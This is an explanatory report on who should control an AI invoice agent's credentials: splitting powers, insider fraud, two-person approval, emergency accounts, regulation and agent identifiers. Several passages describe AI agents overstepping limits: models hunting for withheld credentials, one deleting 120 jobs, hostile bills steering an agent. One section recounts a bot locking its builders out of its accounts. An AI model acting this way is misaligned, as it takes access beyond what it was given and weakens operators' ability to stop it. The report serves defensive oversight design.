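The distributor can deal with an unknown account such as "invoices-backup" only if somebody has the authority to pause the agent, somebody can disable its key, and neither of them created the account. Control over an account combines at least six powers, and a firm can give them to different people.

| Power | What it allows | Holder for the invoice agent | Condition |
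|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Issuing a new account or credential | Systems administrator | The finance director requests it and the operations manager approves |
| Widen | Adding permissions to an existing credential | Systems administrator | The same |
| Use | Acting with the credential | The agent, through the gateway | Assigned tasks only |
| Read the logs | Seeing what the agent did | Auditor and finance director | An outside service keeps the log, and no employee can edit it |
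| Disable | Stopping a credential from working | Finance director, systems administrator or any clerk who uses the agent | Each can act alone |
| Recover | Restoring a disabled account or resetting a lost credential | Systems administrator and operations manager together | Somebody has first explained why it was disabled |

The table makes disabling easy and recovery hard because a mistaken recovery does more harm. If a clerk stops the agent without good reason, the firm pays some bills late, but if an administrator restores an account that an intruder controls, the intruder regains access.

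Creating a key needs the same approval as adding permissions to an existing one. Otherwise, an administrator who can't add a permission to an existing key could issue a new key that has it.

Operators can easily overlook who is able to recover an account. For example, a list of the courier account's administrators wouldn't include the invoice agent, but the agent can recover that account through the invoice mailbox.

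### The candidates

The clerks and the finance director know what the agent is for and would be the first to notice a strange payment. If they held all six powers, they could grant a missing permission in minutes, but they would also be tempted to grant too much access, as the clerk did when she lent the agent her login. Fraud would also be easier, because the people who handle payments could change what the agent can pay. The team should therefore explain what access the agent needs and be able to stop it, but its permissions should be changed only by someone who gains nothing from the changes.

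A central security team can see every system and isn't responsible for paying bills on time. But it may not understand the work, so it may approve whatever the finance department requests or refuse access that the agent needs. Refusing access is also risky, because Anthropic's models searched for credentials most often when they lacked the access a task required. At the distributor, the central team is one systems administrator and whoever covers his holidays. He can keep the inventory, carry out changes and stop any agent, as long as he can't approve his own changes.

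The AI provider knows the model better than any customer does. It can see the same fault at many firms and withdraw the model from all of them. But it can't tell whether a supplier has changed banks, and it earns money while the agent runs. If it held credentials for thousands of customers, it would attract thieves like those who robbed Drift. Providers have also lost track of their own agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack. A provider can already stop its own model without administrator access to the distributor's accounting package.

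The distributor also should not assume that the provider will be liable for the damage. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary contract law still applies, so the distributor should read its contract before it gives the agent a key.

An outside company can supply the independence that a small firm lacks. A security service can keep a copy of the log that no employee can alter, and a bank can hold a payment to a new account until somebody at the firm confirms it by phone. But the firm must also record every outsider with a credential in its inventory, and an outsider may pass the credential to a subcontractor or go out of business while holding the only recovery code. The firm should give outsiders powers that can do little harm on their own, such as reading logs or supplying one of two approvals.

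The last candidate is the AI system itself. It is available at all hours, can't be bribed, and could give up a permission as soon as a task ends. But if it could widen its own access, an attacker could use a bill containing hostile instructions to trick it into doing so. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval.

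Nobody can dismiss an agent or take it to court. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents have no legal personhood, so any authority they have comes from a person or an organisation. An agent that handles a firm's invoices can reasonably have the power to stop itself, give up permissions and request more. Malicious instructions in a bill might cause it to stop, but the firm can survive a late payment.

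### The danger of a sole administrator

In a small firm, one person often sets everything up and keeps all six powers. Suppose the distributor's systems administrator runs the accounting package, the gateway, the agent's settings and the log. He copies the accounting key from the gateway and uses it to replace a supplier's bank details with his own. After the agent pays the next bill, he changes the details back and edits the gateway's log to match. Both changes now appear in the records as the agent's. When the supplier complains, he says the model must have misread a bill, and his colleagues believe him because they have read about agents deleting databases.

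He could also do it without touching the log. He adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to treat a certain notice of a change of bank as genuine, sends the notice, and deletes the line that afternoon. The agent itself makes the change, so every entry in the log is accurate. The nightly comparison of the agent's instructions would miss the line, which is gone by then. To catch him, the firm would need to record each change to the instructions as it happens, somewhere he can't edit.

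Builders of social-media bots have described the same problem. *Setting your pet rock free*, by the AI company Nous Research and its collaborators, explains that a developer with a bot's credentials can post as the bot or delete its posts undetected. A promise to forget the password doesn't help, because nobody can verify it.

An insider may not need to be an administrator to misuse an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad access to files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends that a person approve any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it. A firm's sole administrator would probably review his own requests, so the reviewer also has to be someone other than the requester.

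An honest sole administrator also has reasons to want control divided. If the agent misreads a bill, he can't prove that he wasn't responsible, and if he falls ill, nobody else can stop the agent.

An organisation chart can miss a sole administrator, so the auditor should also run the reach calculation on each person's powers, as she does on an agent's credentials. For example, the systems administrator also runs the firm's login system. He could reset the operations manager's password, log in as her and approve his own request, so he can act alone even though the table shows two people. The firm could fix this by giving the operations manager a physical security key that the administrator can't replace without the finance director's agreement.

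### Two-person approval and emergency access

Two-person approval blocks a change until one person has proposed it and another has agreed, which can cause delays. Suppose each person can independently respond promptly 90% of the time during working hours and 20% of the time at night. If a change needs two particular people, both can respond 0.9² = 81% of the time by day and 0.2² = 4% at night. If any two of three people will do, this rises to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% by day and, by the same calculation, 10.4% at night.

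| Rule | Working hours | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Two particular people | 81% | 4% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 49% |

These figures assume that people are unavailable independently of one another, which isn't true during the week of a trade fair. Still, adding a third approver is an easy improvement. The night figures are more worrying, because nobody would answer about half the time even if three people could each stop the agent alone. The firm needs either someone on call or a gateway that stops the agent automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly.

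The distributor should require two-person approval only for granting new permissions, recovering accounts and deleting logs. One administrator can replace a key with another that has the same permissions. If the distributor replaced all 400 credentials every quarter and a second person spent five minutes approving each replacement, that would add 133 hours of work a year, and the approver would soon stop reading the requests. The auditor can occasionally submit a harmless but improper request to check that the approver rejects it.

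The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest using other agents as approvers. Several agents would have to agree to a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes one would also need a person's approval. But if the agents are copies of one model, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be little more reliable than a single agent's approval.

A more promising suggestion in the same guidance is to separate duties between agents, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the distributor, one agent could read the bills without access to the accounting package. It would fill in a form with the supplier's number, the order number and the amount, and a second agent would enter the payment from the form alone. A hostile bill could still cause a wrong amount, but it couldn't get the second agent to change bank details, because the form has no field for them.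 The firm would have to audit two agents instead of one, but the added protection seems worth the extra work.

Some emergencies leave no time for the normal route, or put it out of action. Firms prepare for this with an emergency account, often called a "break-glass" account after the cover on a fire alarm. The distributor's could have the power to disable and restore the agent's credentials, but not to make payments. Since it is powerful standing access that nobody normally uses, it needs safeguards:

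- Its password should not be in a vault that people open through the login system, because the emergency may be that the login system has failed.
- Its reset link should not go to the invoice mailbox.
- Any use should immediately alert the finance director, the operations manager and the auditor.
- The firm should change the password after each use and test the account twice a year.

Requiring two people to use the emergency account will usually make it unavailable at night, but requiring only one makes that person a sole administrator until morning. The distributor can avoid most of this conflict by using separate emergency accounts for stopping the agent and restoring it. One person can then stop the agent at any hour, and restoring it can wait until the two people it requires arrive at work. A firm whose agent runs something that can't stop, such as cold storage, would have to pay for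 two people on call.

### When nobody has the password

In October 2024, a group from Nous Research and Flashbots, a research organisation that works on blockchain systems, tried giving control to the software, a bot called tee_hee that posted on the social network X. Phala, a company that sells the kind of infrastructure tee_hee used, dates the launch to 29 October. The builders wanted to prove that no human was interfering with the account, which is almost the opposite of an auditor's aim.

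The bot ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps a running program's memory secret even from the machine's owner. The hardware can also issue a signed statement identifying the program. Outsiders can compare this statement with the published code to check that the program has no hidden way for its makers to get in.

The builders gave the program the login for an email account and an X account. According to Nous Research, it then took over both:

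1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email address.
3. It removed any phone number and connected applications, and ended all existing sessions.
4. It obtained an OAuth token and used it to post every 30 minutes.

The program also generated the secret key for a wallet holding the cryptocurrency ether, and kept that key inside the protected hardware. Any auditor who wants to remove someone's access to an account could use the first three steps as a checklist, since changing only the password would have left the builders several other ways in.

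The builders sealed the account passwords for only seven days. After that, the program would print them in a log that the administrator could read, so that people could recover the account or pass it to another AI system. Even during the seven days, the builders could stop the bot by turning off the one machine it ran on.

Other people could intervene as well. The bot's memory and main program were inside the protected hardware, but its language model was outside, and the program reached it through a service called OpenRouter. The builders concede that they had to trust OpenRouter to handle the requests faithfully. X could presumably have suspended the account at any time. Flashbots has since described attacks on this kind of hardware in which someone with physical access inserts a device between the processor and its memory, so the protection depends partly on who has the machine.

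So tee_hee's builders still had partial control of the account. For a week they gave up the power to use or recover it, but they could still disable it by turning off the machine. If the bot had posted something libellous, they could have stopped the next post but not deleted that one. They might also have lost the account permanently by turning the machine off early, because the program had to be running to print the passwords.

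Those risks were tolerable for a bot that posted on X but would be much worse for the invoice agent. Sealing the accounting key with the agent would prevent the systems administrator from secretly using it, but a hostile bill could still steer the agent, and the firm would have fewer ways to respond. It would be better to use the hardware to seal the key inside the gateway, so that nobody could copy it, and let authorised people cancel it in the accounting package. For a firm of this size, separate administrators are probably simpler than using the hardware.

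### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places duties on those who develop or use "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Article 12 requires the systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for developers. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

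These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The previous dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

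The European Union did not change the wording of those four articles. But it gave the European Commission until 2 August 2027 to say which duties it will limit for AI in regulated products, where other product laws give equivalent protection. The limits may affect the developer's duties on logs and oversight, but not Article 26, which applies to the organisation using the system.

An agent that matches bills to orders is unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act. If the distributor also used it to sort job applications, the duties for high-risk systems would probably apply to that work from December 2027. Even then, the Act would require that someone be able to stop the system, but it would not specify who may widen its access or recover its accounts. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. The contractor left in the spring, so by November the firm could lawfully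 have deleted the logs from his last weeks.

### Government guidance and named sponsors

Governments have been more specific in their advice than in their laws. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released guidance it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners. The guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that their policies define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published guidance for government bodies that covers ways to intervene in a system or shut it down safely. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, and for mechanisms to halt them.

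The distributor is already using "low-risk" too broadly. Its agent may pay any matching bill under $500 without asking a clerk. It handles 200 bills a day, so it could pay out almost $100,000 a day if they all fell under the limit. The finance director should also set a daily limit.

Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's directory service for agents' accounts, divides responsibility for each agent between sponsors and owners. Each agent identity must have a sponsor, a person or group who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the firm still needs it. It may also have owners, who manage its credentials and settings. An owner can be software, which allows another system to manage agents automatically. The auditor should therefore check whether an agent's owner is a person, and that no agent owns itself or its own supervisor.

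Sponsors can disable an agent but can't change its credentials. Microsoft's documentation used to say they could re-enable one too. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, Microsoft removed that statement on 4 September and added that a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake must ask an owner or administrator to restore it. As in the distributor's table, many people can stop the agent but only a few can restart it.

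A mandatory sponsor can still be a formality. If a person creates an agent through an application and doesn't choose a sponsor, Microsoft makes that person the sponsor by default. If the contractor had set up the mailbox connection this way, he would have become its sponsor without anyone deciding that he should. A group can also be a sponsor, and in a group of forty, each member may assume that somebody else is overseeing the agent.

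Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* states that when a sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. Simform, a software company, warns that this works only if the firm has recorded who the manager is and set up a workflow for the transfer. The auditor can check what happens at her own firm by creating a dummy agent with a dummy sponsor, putting the sponsor through the leaving process, and seeing who is listed as the agent's sponsor afterwards.

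Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, uses an invented procurement agent to argue for sponsors. The agent runs on an old service account, places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details, and nobody has clear responsibility for it. Bradshaw is right that the agent needed a named sponsor, but naming one wouldn't have stopped it from changing the bank details, because the service account would have had the same permissions. A sponsor helps only if she finds out what the account can do and gets its permissions reduced.

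### Identifiers for agents

A sponsor's name in the distributor's own directory does not help a supplier whose portal the agent has damaged. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much like an aircraft's registration, that anyone dealing with the instance could use to look up information about it. An investigator would know whom to contact, and a website could recognise an agent that had caused trouble before. They think identifiers are most worthwhile where the stakes are high, as in financial transactions.

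In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose extending existing login standards to cover agents' identities and the permissions people have delegated to them.

These proposals would make it easier to find the person responsible, but they don't give that person any power to stop the agent. They also work only if agents carry identifiers. A criminal would leave his off, so services would have to refuse or restrict unidentified agents. Whoever ran the registry could also decide which agents can do business, and somebody would have to check that administrative power too.

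No common identifier exists yet. South warns in a white paper for the OpenID Foundation that vendors may each build their own, forcing developers to connect them one by one and creating several security models with different weaknesses. Otsuka and colleagues found that this had largely happened by April 2026, with products relying on incompatible credential formats and different authorities. Until there is a common identifier, the distributor can give each supplier the name and phone number of a person who can stop the agent.

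### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents cover access beyond what a task requires. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. It should also be willing to refuse power that nobody should give it. When a long task runs into an obstacle, Claude should be slow to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply, and may report that it can't do the job as specified.

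OpenAI's Model Spec (September 2025) addresses credentials more explicitly, forbidding a model to pursue aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating credentials, data or computing power. For high-stakes or open-ended work, the model should keep to an agreed scope that covers which subgoals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must ask for approval. The scope should also include a time limit, after which the model stops unless somebody renews the scope.

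Under either document, an invoice agent that finds a colleague's password in a spreadsheet should leave the password alone and tell the clerk that it can't access the bill. This behavior makes an agent much safer, so a buyer should ask which rules a model's developer has trained it to follow.

But the rules describe what the developers want, and training only partly achieves it. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched for credentials that staff had deliberately kept from them. A model can also accept a rule but misjudge whether it applies, as Opus 5 did when it treated an earlier request to clean up as permission to delete 120 jobs. The invoice agent might break a rule without knowing it, because nobody has told it that the accounting key allows more than the firm intended. The rules also can't stop a thief or a dishonest administrator who uses the key directly.

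Anthropic gives a further reason in the constitution, where it asks Claude to put safety, including support for human oversight, ahead of its other values, partly as insurance in case training has given it bad ones. But Claude learns to support oversight through the same kind of training, which could fail there too. The distributor can't inspect the model to find out whether that training failed, but it can take the full accounting key away from the agent and make sure a clerk knows how to stop the agent.
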